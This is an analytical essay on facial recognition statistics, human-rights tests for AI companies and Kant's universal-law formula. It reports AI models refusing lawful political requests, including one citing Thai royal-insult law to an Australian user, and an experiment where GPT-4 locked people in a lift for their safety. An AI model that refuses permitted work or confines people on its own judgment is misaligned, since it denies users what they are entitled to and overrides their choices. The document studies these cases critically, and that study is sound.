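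Garbett quotes the Met's general argument that the cameras locate people "without resorting to more intrusive, expensive and time-consuming tactics". This is the right kind of argument, but the force has not published the figures to support it. Garbett is a Green member of the London Assembly who wants the Met to stop using the technology, so her conclusions need some caution, but here she relies on written answers from the Mayor. He told her that the police do not collate the costs, because the cameras support wider operations, and that the number of officers at a deployment was not available. Big Brother Watch counters in Biometric Update that these arrests are only 0.15 per cent of all London arrests. That doesn't settle whether the cameras are necessary either, because those few arrests could be of exactly the people whom nobody could find any other way.

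The Croydon pilot comes closest to measuring the effect of facial recognition on crime. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5 per cent against the same period a year earlier, and offences against women and girls by 21 per cent. But a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the cameras from that of the officers deployed with them, or from changes in crime elsewhere in London. The Met had also sent camera vans to Croydon before the pilot, so it was probably already using facial recognition there during the earlier period.

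As a milder measure, the police could use the cameras only for deployments based on specific intelligence, which would scan far fewer people. The 2026 log lists 295 deployments, of which 280 were at crime hotspots, 15 were at events, and none relied on specific intelligence. The police could also avoid places where the cameras find few wanted people. On 18 June officers made 13 arrests from 10,605 faces at Walthamstow Central, and on 6 August they made one from 28,189 at Leicester Square. Single days prove little, but Westminster's figures for the whole of 2025 show a similar pattern. Limiting the watchlist to people wanted for serious violence would reduce the number of stops but help passers-by less, since the cameras would still scan everyone.

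A trial could settle much of this. The Met could pair similar hotspots and draw lots to decide which of each pair gets cameras and which gets the same number of officers without them. It could then publish arrests per officer-hour, the offences involved, and crime in both places and the surrounding streets. The Met has shown that the cameras help, but not yet that a milder measure would fail. A court might still accept less evidence, as the courts did in Bridges. The case for the station trial is much weaker, because on its results so far the cameras have contributed nothing.

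### Two error rates for the same ten mistakes

The Met's release gives a false alert rate of 0.0003 per cent. The same ten errors can also be reported as 0.48 per cent, about 1,500 times higher, and both figures are correct:

10 / 3,147,436 faces = 0.0003 per cent

10 / 2,077 alerts = 0.48 per cent

Dividing false alerts by faces scanned gives a passer-by's risk of being wrongly flagged, roughly one in 315,000. Dividing false alerts by all alerts gives the chance that an alert is wrong, roughly one in 208, which is the rate an officer should consider when deciding whether to stop someone. The rates are so far apart because hardly anyone who walks past is on the watchlist.

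The British Transport Police trial shows how misleading the rate per face can be by itself. By June the system had produced one alert from 330,000 faces, and it was false. That is 0.0003 per cent of faces, the same as the Met's rate, but 100 per cent of alerts. The rate per face depends mostly on the software and its threshold, whereas the rate per alert also depends on how many wanted people pass by. Neither rate includes the wanted people the cameras missed, and a higher threshold would reduce false alerts but miss more wanted people.

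According to the Met, officers did not stop four of the ten people falsely flagged and spoke to the other six for under five minutes. Correct alerts can also burden people, for instance when officers stop someone who is on the list because of a court order and turns out to be obeying it. Garbett counts 925 people whom officers stopped in 2025 without taking further action, compared with 1,130 arrests.

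### Eight out of ten

Eight of the ten people the system wrongly flagged were Black. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that the Met called the sample very small and the imbalance "not statistically significant". Whether it is significant depends on what share of the people scanned were Black.

Suppose that every passer-by has the same chance of setting off a false alert, and that a share p of passers-by are Black. The chance that at least eight of ten false alerts fall on Black people is then:

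45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰

With p = 0.4 the terms are 0.0106, 0.0016 and 0.0001, which add up to about 1.2 per cent.

| Share of passers-by who were Black | Chance of eight or more out of ten |
|---|---|
| 13.5% (London's population in the 2021 census) | about 4 in a million |
| 40% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 60% | 17% |

By the usual 5 per cent standard, then, the Met's statement holds only if about half or more of the people scanned were Black, or if the force made some other comparison. The true share is unknown, but it is probably above the London average because the Met often deploys in areas with many Black residents. According to London Assembly notes by Green researchers, 92 of the 180 deployments in 2024 were in areas with a higher proportion of Black residents than the city as a whole. But shoppers on a high street do not all live in the area, so the share among people scanned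 could differ from the share among residents.

Biased software is one possible explanation, and the make-up of the watchlist is another. If Black people are over-represented on the watchlist, a Black passer-by has more faces to be confused with, so even software that is equally accurate for everyone would wrongly flag more Black people. That would be a problem with policing rather than the algorithm, and a better algorithm would only partly fix it. Biometric Update notes that the Met relies on tests by the National Physical Laboratory, which it says found no statistically significant bias, and that others dispute this analysis.

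To tell these explanations apart, the Met would have to publish the ethnic make-up of its watchlists and of a sample of passers-by at each deployment. It could also publish the ethnicity of the people wrongly flagged in the 17 confirmed false alerts in the 2026 log, which would nearly triple the sample of false alerts. South Wales Police lost on a related point in Bridges, where the Court of Appeal found that the force had not done enough to check its software for racial bias.

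### Weighing what is left

Alexy's scale gives an idea of what would remain in dispute if the missing figures were favourable. Suppose catching people wanted for serious crimes scores 4, and the evidence that the cameras add to ordinary policing is plausible, which scores 1/2. If the scan is a light interference, scored 1, then W = 1/(4 × 1/2) = 1/2 and the cameras pass. If it is moderate, scored 2, then W = 2/(4 × 1/2) = 1, a stalemate. Strong trial results would raise the evidence score to 1 and lower W in the moderate case to 1/2, so the cameras would pass there too.

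The score for the benefit is open to argument too. The Met stresses that over a quarter of the arrests were of people involved in violence against women and girls. Garbett stresses that the most common kind of arrest was for theft and similar offences. Both claims about the 962 arrests are true. If the benefit is only moderate, scored 2, and the evidence for it is only plausible, a light interference produces a tie and a moderate one fails.

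The High Court in Bridges described scanning a face and deleting the result within a second as a very limited interference, since no officer saw any personal information and the system kept nothing. Garbett compares the scan to giving a fingerprint in order to go shopping, and objects that it treats everyone as a suspect. Better data can't settle how serious the interference is, because both sides agree on what the system does.

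They also differ on whether the number of people affected matters. In Bridges, the Court of Appeal held that a negligible effect on each person does not become weightier because many people experience it. This is reasonable if the complaint is each person's own loss of privacy, but less convincing if the harm is the loss of the street as a place where people can go unnoticed, since only large-scale scanning can cause that loss.

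Some people change their behaviour because of the cameras. Carlo has avoided protests where police deployed them. A 2019 report by the London Policing Ethics Panel, which Garbett cites, found that younger people and Londoners from Asian, Black and Mixed ethnic groups were much more likely to say they would stay away from events with facial recognition. The BBC reports that 85 per cent of respondents to a survey by the Mayor's office backed using the technology to find serious and violent criminals, people wanted by the courts, and people who are a risk to themselves. Majority support is a reason for an elected government to act, but it cannot show that the burden on a minority is fair. People who accept both findings still differ on how much the minority's reluctance should count.

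Another question is whether to judge the cameras as they are or as they may become. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that Big Brother Watch wants the Met to stop using them until Parliament has legislated. The government has already consulted on a new legal framework. The Met planned permanent cameras for Oxford Street from December 2026, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026). A court deciding a single case has good reason to set such plans aside, but a citizen deciding whether to support the vans may reasonably consider them.

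## Using the human-rights test on companies and AI models

The Metropolitan Police buys its face-matching software from a private company. Because human rights treaties bind states, Thompson could rely on the European Convention against the police but not against the supplier. For the same reason, nobody could use it to sue a supermarket that scans its customers' faces, or an AI company whose chatbot refuses to discuss an election. The UN has tried to fill this gap by asking companies to identify the harms they may cause and deal with the worst first. Some researchers go further and apply the same questions to a company's rules as to a state's laws.

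### The UN Guiding Principles

In 2011 the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not a treaty. Under them, states must protect people from abuse by companies, companies should respect human rights, and both should provide a remedy when business activity causes harm. A company's responsibility does not depend on what its government has ratified. Principle 19 extends it to harm linked to the company through its business partners. Under Principle 23, a company that faces conflicting demands should look for ways to honour international standards anyway.

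The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) applies both principles to AI developers. The Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, concludes that developers should address restrictions that their models carry into clients' products and help those clients understand when government pressure has shaped an answer.

The main tool is due diligence, the continuing work of finding, reducing, monitoring and reporting the harm a business may do. A company that can't address every harm at once ranks them by severity. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) summarises the three measures of severity as scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and remediability (whether anyone can put it right). It also mentions that AI translation errors have already led to the rejection of refugees' asylum applications. If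 a firm sells machine translation for asylum interviews, a mistranslated date can send someone back to a country where they face torture. Storing transcripts to improve the product affects every applicant's privacy, but the firm can delete them. The mistranslation ranks first even though it affects fewer people, because the harm is graver and nobody can undo it.

Proportionality lets a police force defend an interference by pointing to the crimes it prevents, whereas ranking harms compares them only with one another. Under the Guiding Principles, a company cannot offset a harm by doing good elsewhere, which is stricter than the test for states. But every translation system makes some mistakes, and the firm cannot determine from the ranking alone how many are acceptable in a product that also helps applicants make themselves understood.

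### An impact assessment, stage by stage

An impact assessment turns due diligence into a procedure that outsiders can check. The Council of Europe's committee on AI adopted one, HUDERIA, in 2024 for governments and companies. An earlier proposal, the *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022), linked AI systems to specific treaty articles, such as Articles 10 (expression) and 11 (assembly) of the European Convention on Human Rights.

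HUDERIA has four stages. In the first, a context-based risk analysis, the translation firm would describe the system and its setting, list the rights at stake and decide whether the risk justifies the full procedure. It clearly does here, since a mistake can expose someone to torture and applicants can't realistically refuse the tool. In the second, the firm would consult the people affected, such as former applicants, interpreters and refugee lawyers. They may know things the engineers don't, for instance that speakers of some dialect use one word for both "brother" and "cousin", which can make a truthful applicant seem to be lying.

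The firm then carries out the risk and impact assessment, judging each harm by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability. It should not simply multiply probability by severity, because a common nuisance could then outrank a rare deportation that leads to torture. Finally, the firm writes a mitigation plan, in which avoiding a harm takes priority over reducing it, and reducing it takes priority over paying compensation. The firm might require that a human interpreter check any passage an official relies on to refuse a claim. It repeats the assessment when it adds a language or replaces the model.

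HUDERIA is not binding, and whoever carries out the assessment decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require public bodies and some companies to do a comparable assessment before they first use certain high-risk systems. The UN is also working on a guide to due diligence for individual products, according to Research ICT Africa's *Human Rights at the drawing board* (2026).

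### Reading a usage policy as if it were a law

An AI company's usage policy is much like a statute, listing what users may not do with its models. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, tested eight providers' policies from May and June 2025 against the Article 19 conditions for restricting expression, counting a public and detailed written policy as the "law".

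For hate speech, the researchers checked whether each policy named the protected groups, gave a reason for the restriction, specified the forbidden content and exempted anyone, such as journalists. For disinformation, they checked whether it defined the term and named a specific harm. They also looked for a stated legitimate aim and evidence that the company had considered milder tools, chosen the least intrusive one and checked that it worked.

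Seven of the eight companies had rules on these subjects, but none stated a legitimate aim or fully explained what harm its disinformation rule should prevent. Only Mistral AI gave a closed list of protected groups, but its terms of service contained another list that ended in "etc." DeepSeek banned content that was "hateful," "offensive," or "vulgar." The researchers also sent each company's model 64 lawful but controversial requests.

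| Provider | Written policies (out of 16) | Requests answered | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 11 | 100% | 65% |
| OpenAI | 4 | 80% | 60% |
| Anthropic | 7 | 73% | 59% |
| Google | 4 | 91% | 58% |
| Meta | 3 | 95% | 58% |
| Mistral AI | 4 | 95% | 46% |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 80% | 32% |
| Alibaba | 2 | 53% | 22% |

xAI got the best mark for written policies, probably because it had no rules on hate speech or disinformation that could fail. An audit of free expression alone rewards this. A full human-rights test would not necessarily do so, since Article 20 of the covenant requires states to prohibit incitement to hatred, and a model that writes incitement on request can harm other people's rights. The marking on necessity was also generous. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI passed because their technical reports or public statements described efforts to refuse less, as when Meta reported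 that refusals on debated topics had fallen from 7 per cent to under 2. That shows a company has noticed the cost of refusing, but not that it chose the least intrusive rule.

The companies' written policies were a poor guide to how their models behaved. Meta scored 3 for its policies and its model answered 95 per cent of the requests, while Anthropic scored 7 and its model answered 73 per cent. BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Policies and Enforcement* explains that usage policies set out what users may do, while separate model policies govern the model's behaviour, which may be one reason for the mismatch.

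Calvet-Bademunt, one of the audit's leaders, returned to the subject in *AI Usage Policies Should Be Aligned with International Human Rights Law*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It covers only rules on misinformation and disinformation, and compares the public policies of eight leading providers as of 21 January 2026. Its criteria again follow legality, legitimacy, and necessity with proportionality, this time as concrete checks that machine-learning teams can use when drafting rules and enforcement guidance. The policies had familiar faults. Bans were vague, the companies did not properly explain how the forbidden content would cause harm, and they wrote little about less restrictive alternatives.

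A rule that met the criteria might forbid false statements about when, where or how to vote, because they can stop people from voting. It would exempt fiction and research, and have the model give the official information instead of refusing. Most "do not generate misinformation" clauses could be rewritten this way without allowing anything dangerous.

The verdict on a company also depends on which of its practices are tested. Amnesty International's *Unlawful by design* (2026) uses the same body of law to reach a far harsher conclusion, that generative AI systems trained on unlawfully scraped web data conflict with human rights through their design, development and deployment. A company could write a perfect disinformation rule and still face that complaint, because the complaint concerns the privacy of the people in the training data.

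### Refusals that follow other countries' laws

Auditors can also test the models' behaviour directly. In March 2026 the Oversight Board sent requests about leaders and institutions in ten places to ten models from six companies. Five of the places actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The Board repeated each prompt five times and collected 13,524 responses. When it asked for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused 14 per cent of requests about the permissive places and 34 per cent about the restrictive ones.

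The requests came from Australia, where Thailand's law against insulting the king does not apply, but Gemini 3 Pro cited that law when it refused to write a flyer against him. Such a refusal plainly fails the legality step, because no law that applied to the user required it. The Board could not determine the cause, which may be the training data, deliberate rules or both. The comparison covered only five places on each side, so some other difference between the two groups could also explain part of the gap in refusal rates. Refusal rates did not differ significantly for requests that asked the models for an opinion.

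### Negative rights as limits on an AI system

Developers could try to build rights into a model instead of judging it afterwards. In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023) propose doing this with negative rights, which protect people from interference, such as the right not to be killed. Positive rights entitle people to something, such as schooling. Articles 3 to 21 of the Universal Declaration are mainly negative and Articles 22 to 27 mainly positive, according to *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026). Bajgar and Horenovsky leave positive rights to the state and would start with the most widely accepted negative rights, such as life and property.

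Under their proposal, an AI system pursues whatever goal its owner sets, but first predicts which of its possible plans may violate a negative right and discards them. They borrow their definition of a violation from law. A behaviour complies if and only if a designated system of adjudication, applying an agreed convention, would judge that it does. The adjudicators would hear only a small minority of cases, and a machine-learning classifier would learn to predict the rest by treating their rulings as the correct answers.

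*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that suggests what the human-rights test might prevent. The researchers put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. This duty led the model to lock a couple in the lift for their own safety when they insisted on going to the lobby during an epidemic lockdown. A system that only had to avoid depriving people of their liberty would not have locked them in.

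The weak point is that most negative rights are qualified. A lockdown also restricts liberty, perhaps justifiably, so a classifier has to learn when confining people is proportionate, and judges often disagree about that. Bajgar and Horenovsky admit that they frame the technical problem without offering a concrete solution, and that parts of their argument assume future systems will be good at predicting the effects of their actions. They also set military uses aside.

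Raman and colleagues measure risks to rights instead of constraining the system. They choose tasks from a real setting, design metrics for them and interpret the results for each right separately. They tested five models on writing news about Donald Trump's false claim, in a 2024 presidential debate, that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. A model could undermine access to information by repeating the claim without marking it as false, by leaving it out or playing it down, or by denying it without evidence. They use the rate of bad outputs to measure likelihood, a severity score to measure scale, and differences between social groups to measure scope. They leave remediability out of the metrics because whether an editor catches the error depends on the newsroom. A model's scores alone are therefore not enough to judge whether a newspaper's use of it is acceptable.

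Three Google employees, Vazquez Llorente, Javed and Prabhakaran (2026), tried using human rights as a training signal in *Can AI Agents Be Aligned with Human Rights?* They had two small models grade 100 simulated failures by AI agents, using one rubric drawn from the Universal Declaration and another compiled from government and company safety rules. In one case, an agent wrongly told a user that a surgical suture was patentable because it had missed a description in a Japanese manual. The feedback under the safety rules recommended disclaimers and a patent attorney. The feedback under the human-rights rubric raised patients' access to affordable treatment and suggested humanitarian licensing. The human-rights feedback considered more of the people affected, but neither piece of feedback, as described, addressed the missed manual. The paper leaves the handling of conflicts between rights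 to future research.

### The same rule, read differently

All these designs require different models to interpret a written rule in much the same way. He and colleagues tested this with 56 rules adapted from the constitution that Anthropic published in 2023 for its model Claude. Several of the rules paraphrase the Universal Declaration. Five open models judged whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, the five failed to agree in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must clearly recognise a right to equality, fair treatment and protection against discrimination, they failed to agree in more than 85 per cent.

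The 85 per cent figure is less alarming than it sounds, because one dissenting model out of five is enough to break the agreement and the conversations were a general sample. For example, a reply that fixes a spreadsheet does not recognise anyone's right to equality, and models can reasonably differ on whether it breaks the rule. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about whether the rule applies.

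He and colleagues then tried rewording rules. They had one model judge each reply under twelve styles of legal interpretation, such as reading a rule narrowly or broadly, and measured disagreement by entropy:

D = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of the twelve readings that give a particular answer, and the sum runs over the possible answers. D is zero when all the readings agree. For yes-or-no answers, with logarithms to base 2, an even split gives 1 and an eleven-to-one split gives about 0.41. For three rules based on rights, average disagreement fell sharply once they became prohibitions.

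| Subject of the rule | Original wording | D | New wording | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture and slavery | must "discourage and oppose" | 0.265 | must not "promote or condone" | 0.027 |
| Privacy, family, property | must "respect" | 0.345 | must not "infringe upon" | 0.096 |
| Thought, expression, religion | must "respect" | 0.317 | must not contain content that "violates" | 0.051 |

This agreement supports Bajgar and Horenovsky's preference for negative rights, but the readings could agree and still be wrong. Most of the people who checked the new wordings saw no substantial shift in meaning, yet the new torture rule is plainly less strict. A neutral description of torture breaks the original rule but arguably satisfies the revised one. The twelve readings also came from a single model, so they were more likely to agree than readings from different models or people.

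*UDHRBench* (2026), a set of test questions based on the Universal Declaration, shows that models also differ when rights are clearly at stake. One question was whether a government should seize indigenous burial grounds to build a public hospital for 50,000 people. ChatGPT-5 put the community's cultural and property rights first, while Grok favoured the state on utilitarian grounds. Models rarely denied a right openly, but they often used sensible-sounding reasons to reach a prohibited conclusion.

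Such reasons are not always a fault, because the test for qualified rights is largely about weighing reasons for limiting them. Nobody can answer the hospital question without knowing whether another site was available. *UDHRBench* also criticises ChatGPT-5 for accepting illegally obtained evidence that conclusively proves guilt. The European Court of Human Rights excludes evidence obtained by torture, but it does not hold that illegally obtained evidence always makes a trial unfair.

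### Companies as lawmakers and judges

Companies never signed the treaties, as the Future of Free Speech concedes. Google, Anthropic and Meta have publicly committed to human rights standards, but a company can drop such a commitment far more easily than a state can leave a treaty. The better reply to this objection is that states must protect people from harm by private parties, so a parliament can make parts of the Guiding Principles binding in national law. Until it does, a finding that a company has failed the test is grounds for criticism but seldom for a lawsuit.

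The objection that companies have no legislature is harder to answer. Legality in the covenant requires a law as well as clear wording, and voters can replace lawmakers. A public usage policy can be just as clear, but the company can rewrite it overnight, and users have no vote unless the company invites them to help write the rules. Laws are not always better, however. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) counts 282 measures against false or harmful online information in force worldwide, and "truth-policing" remains among the most common approaches. A company that applied all of them worldwide would probably restrict more speech than the covenant allows.

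A company's refusal usually interferes less with a user's rights than a state ban does, because users can switch companies but can't opt out of the criminal law. Someone whose chatbot won't write a protest flyer can try another. This argument is weaker when many products run on a few models. A refusal built into one model can reappear in every product built on it, and the user may not know which model that is.

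Companies that assess their own products have a conflict of interest. UN experts have asked them to set up grievance mechanisms for people harmed by AI, according to JURIST's *UN says use of artificial intelligence must comply with international human rights*, but a mechanism run by the company only partly resolves that conflict. The Oversight Board is closer to a court because its decisions on individual posts bind Meta, but its findings on other companies' models are not binding. Outside reviewers also lack evidence. In the 2025 audit, none of the eight providers meaningfully disclosed its training data, so an outsider could show that a model refused a request but usually not why.

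## Testing a use with Kant's universal-law formula

Kant's universal-law test applies to a maxim, which includes the purpose of the action. An outsider who can show that a model refused a request, but not why, therefore cannot begin the test. Anyone who knows the purpose can apply the test, as readily to a stranger on the phone as to a police force.

### The four steps

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the test as a procedure, following the philosophers Onora O'Neill and John Rawls:

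1. Write down the maxim, with its act, circumstances and purpose.
2. Imagine a world in which everyone with that purpose, in those circumstances, does this act as if by a law of nature.
3. Ask whether the maxim makes sense in that world. If it does not, there is a contradiction in conception.
4. If it does, ask whether a rational person could will to act on it there. If not, there is a contradiction in the will.

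A maxim that gets through all four steps is permissible.

The plan in Kant's best-known example fails at the third step. A man needs money and considers promising to repay a loan, knowing he never will. If everyone in need did this, lenders would believe nobody and "would laugh about every such utterance as vain pretense", so the man's promise would not get him a loan.

Another man, who is well off and decides never to help people in hardship, fails at the fourth step. Kant grants that the human race could survive under this rule. But the man will sometimes need help himself, and if he willed the rule as a law, he would rob himself of that help. *About the Groundwork*, a teaching text, gives one common reading of how the two cases differ. The lying borrower defeats a purpose he happens to have, getting the money, whereas the man who won't help defeats his own well-being, a purpose he necessarily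 has as a rational agent.

A contradiction in conception gives a perfect duty, which allows no exceptions for convenience, so nobody may ever act on the lying borrower's maxim. A contradiction in the will gives an imperfect duty, which requires action only sometimes and to some extent. Suppose a software firm never reports the security flaws it finds in other companies' products, to save staff time. It could hardly want nobody to report the flaws in its own products, so it has to report some, but it may choose which and how many.

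The test looks for a contradiction in what a person is trying to do, not for whether anyone would like the imagined world. John Stuart Mill thought Kant had shown only that nobody would choose the results of everyone adopting an immoral rule. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, answers that a test of that kind would be circular. Kant wants to prove that a rational person must be moral, so he cannot start by defining a rational person as one who rejects bad outcomes. Kant says something similar about wrongdoers. They don't want their maxim to become a law, but want everyone else to keep the opposite law while they make an exception for themselves.

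### What counts as a contradiction, and the problem of violence

Philosophers disagree about what kind of contradiction Kant meant, and Korsgaard sorts their answers into three readings. All three condemn the lying promise, but they differ over violence.

On the logical reading, the act becomes inconceivable. Promising is a practice that exists only while people mostly follow its rules. If everybody in need broke them, there would be no such thing as a promise to repay, so the borrower could not make one. Killing does not depend on a practice. Korsgaard imagines a mother who kills children that cry at night so that she can sleep, and points out that a world in which every mother did this is conceivable. Paul Dietrichson, who raised a similar case, proposed to rule it out at the fourth step instead. Korsgaard objects that the fourth step gives only wide duties, which nobody can enforce, whereas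 the duty not to murder a child is strict and enforceable.

On the teleological reading, acts and instincts have natural purposes, and a maxim fails if making it universal would work against those purposes. Kant argues this way against suicide. Self-love exists to preserve life, so a law under which it destroyed life would contradict itself. The reading seems to suit violence because it can assign a natural purpose even to acts that do not depend on a practice. But the suicidal person in Kant's example does not care whether the instinct works properly, and can answer that nature may do without it. In H. J. Paton's subtler version, the standard is a harmony of all human purposes. Korsgaard replies that this assumes people need promises for that harmony, which is the kind of thing the test should show.

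O'Neill and Korsgaard defend the practical reading, on which a maxim fails if the act would no longer achieve the person's purpose once everyone with that purpose did it. Korsgaard suggests imagining the act as the standard procedure for getting the result. For example, someone second in line for a job might plan to murder the front runner. Murder would still kill people if everyone did it, but it would not secure the job, because anyone else who wanted it would murder the new holder. Korsgaard argues that wanting something means wanting to be secure in possessing it. Employers would also change how they hired, perhaps by keeping candidates' names secret, just as a university would drop an entrance exam on which everyone cheated.

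This covers violence for gain, but Korsgaard admits that it does not cover killing out of revenge or hatred, because the killer wants an immediate result that universal practice would not prevent. Stapleford (2007), in *On the Contradiction in Conception Test of the Categorical Imperative*, objects that the logical reading is more faithful to Kant's text and that Korsgaard misunderstands the role of teleology in Kant. Korsgaard accepts that Kant's language supports all three readings and rests her case mainly on philosophical grounds. The practical reading is the easiest to use for judging technology, because people can investigate whether a trick would still work if it were the normal way of doing things.

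### A seller with a cloned voice

Suppose a seller copies a young woman's voice from her online videos and phones her father, pretending to be her, to talk him into a purchase. The maxim is "When I have something to sell, I will phone people in a cloned voice that passes for a relative's, to get them to buy it". To see what would happen if every seller did this, assume that a listener gains 100 on average by acting on a genuine call from a relative and loses 900 by acting on a fake one. If a share f of the calls are fake and nobody can tell them apart, acting on a call is worth on average:

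100 × (1 − f) − 900 × f = 100 − 1,000f

The average gain per call is zero when f, the share of fake calls, is 0.1. If 5 per cent of calls are fake, listeners still gain 50 per call by acting on them. If 20 per cent are fake, they lose 100. Sensible listeners therefore stop responding once more than 10 per cent of calls are fake. A household that gets 20 genuine calls a month from relatives would pass that point with its third fake one. If every seller used cloned voices, the calls would soon sell nothing. The maxim fails at the third step because the practice would defeat its own purpose.

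The practical reading explains this verdict better than the logical one. In the imagined world, people can still clone voices and phone strangers, but they can't profit from it.

However, the verdict depends on the share of calls that are fake. If listeners gain G from responding to a genuine call and lose L from responding to a fake one, they stop responding when that share exceeds G / (G + L).

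| Gain from a genuine call | Loss from a fake call | Listeners stop responding above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 10% fake |
| 100 | 100 | 50% fake |
| 100 | 25 | 80% fake |
| 8,100 | 900 | 90% fake |

The third row might describe a seller whose goods are decent but overpriced, and the fourth a caller who claims to be a daughter in danger. A parent would respond to such calls even if eight or nine in ten were fake, because responding could save her life, so this trick could survive as a universal practice. The cruellest version is therefore the hardest to rule out with this test, which measures how easily trust breaks down rather than how bad it is to abuse it.

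A Kantian could reply that families would adapt, for instance by agreeing on a secret word, and that fake calls would then fail whatever the stakes. That is plausible, but the verdict would still depend on how families happen to behave. A second reply is that the seller also needs to reach his own family in an emergency, and so could not will a world in which nobody trusted a familiar voice. But that is a contradiction in the will, which gives only an imperfect duty, one to be followed sometimes and to some extent, and nobody thinks the duty to refrain from fraud is that weak.

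### Choosing the description

The test is weakest at its first step, because any act fits many true descriptions and the result can change with the one chosen. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued in 1958 that Kant's rule is "useless without stipulations as to what shall count as a relevant description". O'Neill, in *From Principles to Practice*, recalls Anscombe's example of a man moving his arm up and down. He is also pumping water, poisoning a water supply, poisoning the people in a villa and killing a group of war criminals. These descriptions differ in moral importance.

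The seller's act can likewise be described as using audio software, phoning a potential customer, or deceiving a father about who is calling. Only the third description gives a maxim that fails the test.

A person can also choose a very narrow description instead of a vague one. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) gives the example "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money". Very few people are called John Doe, so their lies would not destroy anyone's trust, and the maxim passes. The seller could do the same by writing "When it is 3 March and I am selling stairlifts in Leeds". A few dozen calls would leave the share of fakes far below 10 per cent.

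One reply is that everyone in the imagined world would know the law. The Stanford Encyclopedia assumes this in its account of the lying promise. If people knew that sellers imitated relatives on 3 March, they would ignore such calls on that day, and the narrow maxim would fail after all. This reply works when the victim can see the circumstance, but not when the circumstance is the caller's name, which the trick conceals.

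A better reply is that the maxim must state the person's actual reason. Dietrichson's original example was a woman who resolves to kill her baby if it weighs less than six pounds. Korsgaard answers that this is not a properly formed maxim, since the weight is no reason for the killing. A practical check, which rules out most attempts to cheat, is to change a detail and ask whether the person would still act. If the seller would still make the call on 4 March, or in York, those details do not belong in his maxim.

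But some narrow maxims are sincere. The seller may know that his trick works only while it is rare, and may hold the maxim "As long as fewer than one in ten such calls is fake, I will use a cloned voice to make sales". If every seller acted on it, they would all stop near the threshold, and each fake call up to that point would work. The maxim produces no contradiction, and the check does not remove the condition, because it is a real part of the seller's reason.

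### False alarms and misses

Many harmless acts depend on the condition "as long as few others do it", which a Kantian might want to ban from maxims. For example, a driver may charge an electric car at two in the morning because electricity is cheap then. If everyone who wanted cheap electricity did so, demand would peak at two and the price would rise. Without the condition, the maxim fails the test because universalizing it would defeat its purpose, although the driver wrongs nobody and even helps the grid.

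The obvious repair is to rewrite the maxim as "I will charge my car whenever demand is lowest". The new maxim passes, but it has the same form as the seller's "whenever fakes are rare". Korsgaard writes that the test reveals "unfairness, deception, and cheating", because it picks out acts that work only as exceptions. The driver's act also works only as an exception, but it isn't unfair. The difference is that the seller needs the father to believe something false. A Kantian needs another standard, such as the humanity formula, to count that difference as decisive.

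Careful wording deals with some other alleged false alarms. F. H. Bradley objected that "succour the poor" contradicts itself, since if everyone did it there would be no poor people left to help. Korsgaard replies that the purpose is to relieve poverty, and a world without poverty achieves that purpose better. Singh mentions critics who worry that the test forbids a man to marry a man, because if all men did so, people would stop having children. Kantians often respond by rewriting the maxim so that the circumstance is loving a man, not being one. On the practical reading, the original maxim already seems to pass, because the man's purpose is to spend his life with his husband, and other men's marriages do not prevent that.

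The test is harder to correct when it permits a wrong use. A man who uses a drone to kill someone out of revenge would still get his revenge in a world where every vengeful person did the same, so the test doesn't rule out the killing. Korsgaard argues that Kant designed the test for a different kind of wrong, the everyday temptation to make an exception of oneself, and that the humanity formula easily shows why such killings are wrong. This suggests that the universal-law test suits uses that depend on other people's honesty, such as posting fake reviews or handing in a chatbot's essay as one's own, but is a poor guide to cruel uses.

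### Hegel's charge that the formula is empty

Georg Wilhelm Friedrich Hegel objected that the formula has no content of its own. Kant had argued that if everyone kept money left with them for safekeeping, nobody would leave deposits. Hegel answered that a world without deposits, or even without property, contains no contradiction, so Kant must have assumed from the start that property is good. In *Acting on Principle*, O'Neill quotes Hegel's summary: "where there is nothing, there can be no contradiction either".

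Korsgaard replies that the contradiction is in the man, not in the world without deposits. He wants to use the system of deposits to enrich himself while willing a law under which the system would not exist. Kant need not assume that everyone values deposits, because the man himself relies on them.

This seems right but limited, as file sharing shows. One person copies new songs without paying because she wants a steady supply of free new music. If musicians live on their sales and everyone who wants music does the same, the supply ends, so her maxim fails. Another person shares the same files because he wants to end copyright. If everyone who wanted that did the same, he would get what he wanted, so his maxim passes. The formula is not empty, since it distinguishes the two maxims. But Hegel asked whether there should be property at all, and the formula cannot settle whether there should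 be copyright.

O'Neill adds that critics often call Kant's ethics empty while also complaining that it is rigid and ignores circumstances. These charges are incompatible, because a principle that prescribes nothing cannot prescribe too rigidly. O'Neill sets out to show that a purely formal test can guide action in at least some important respects, a modest claim that fits the cases above.

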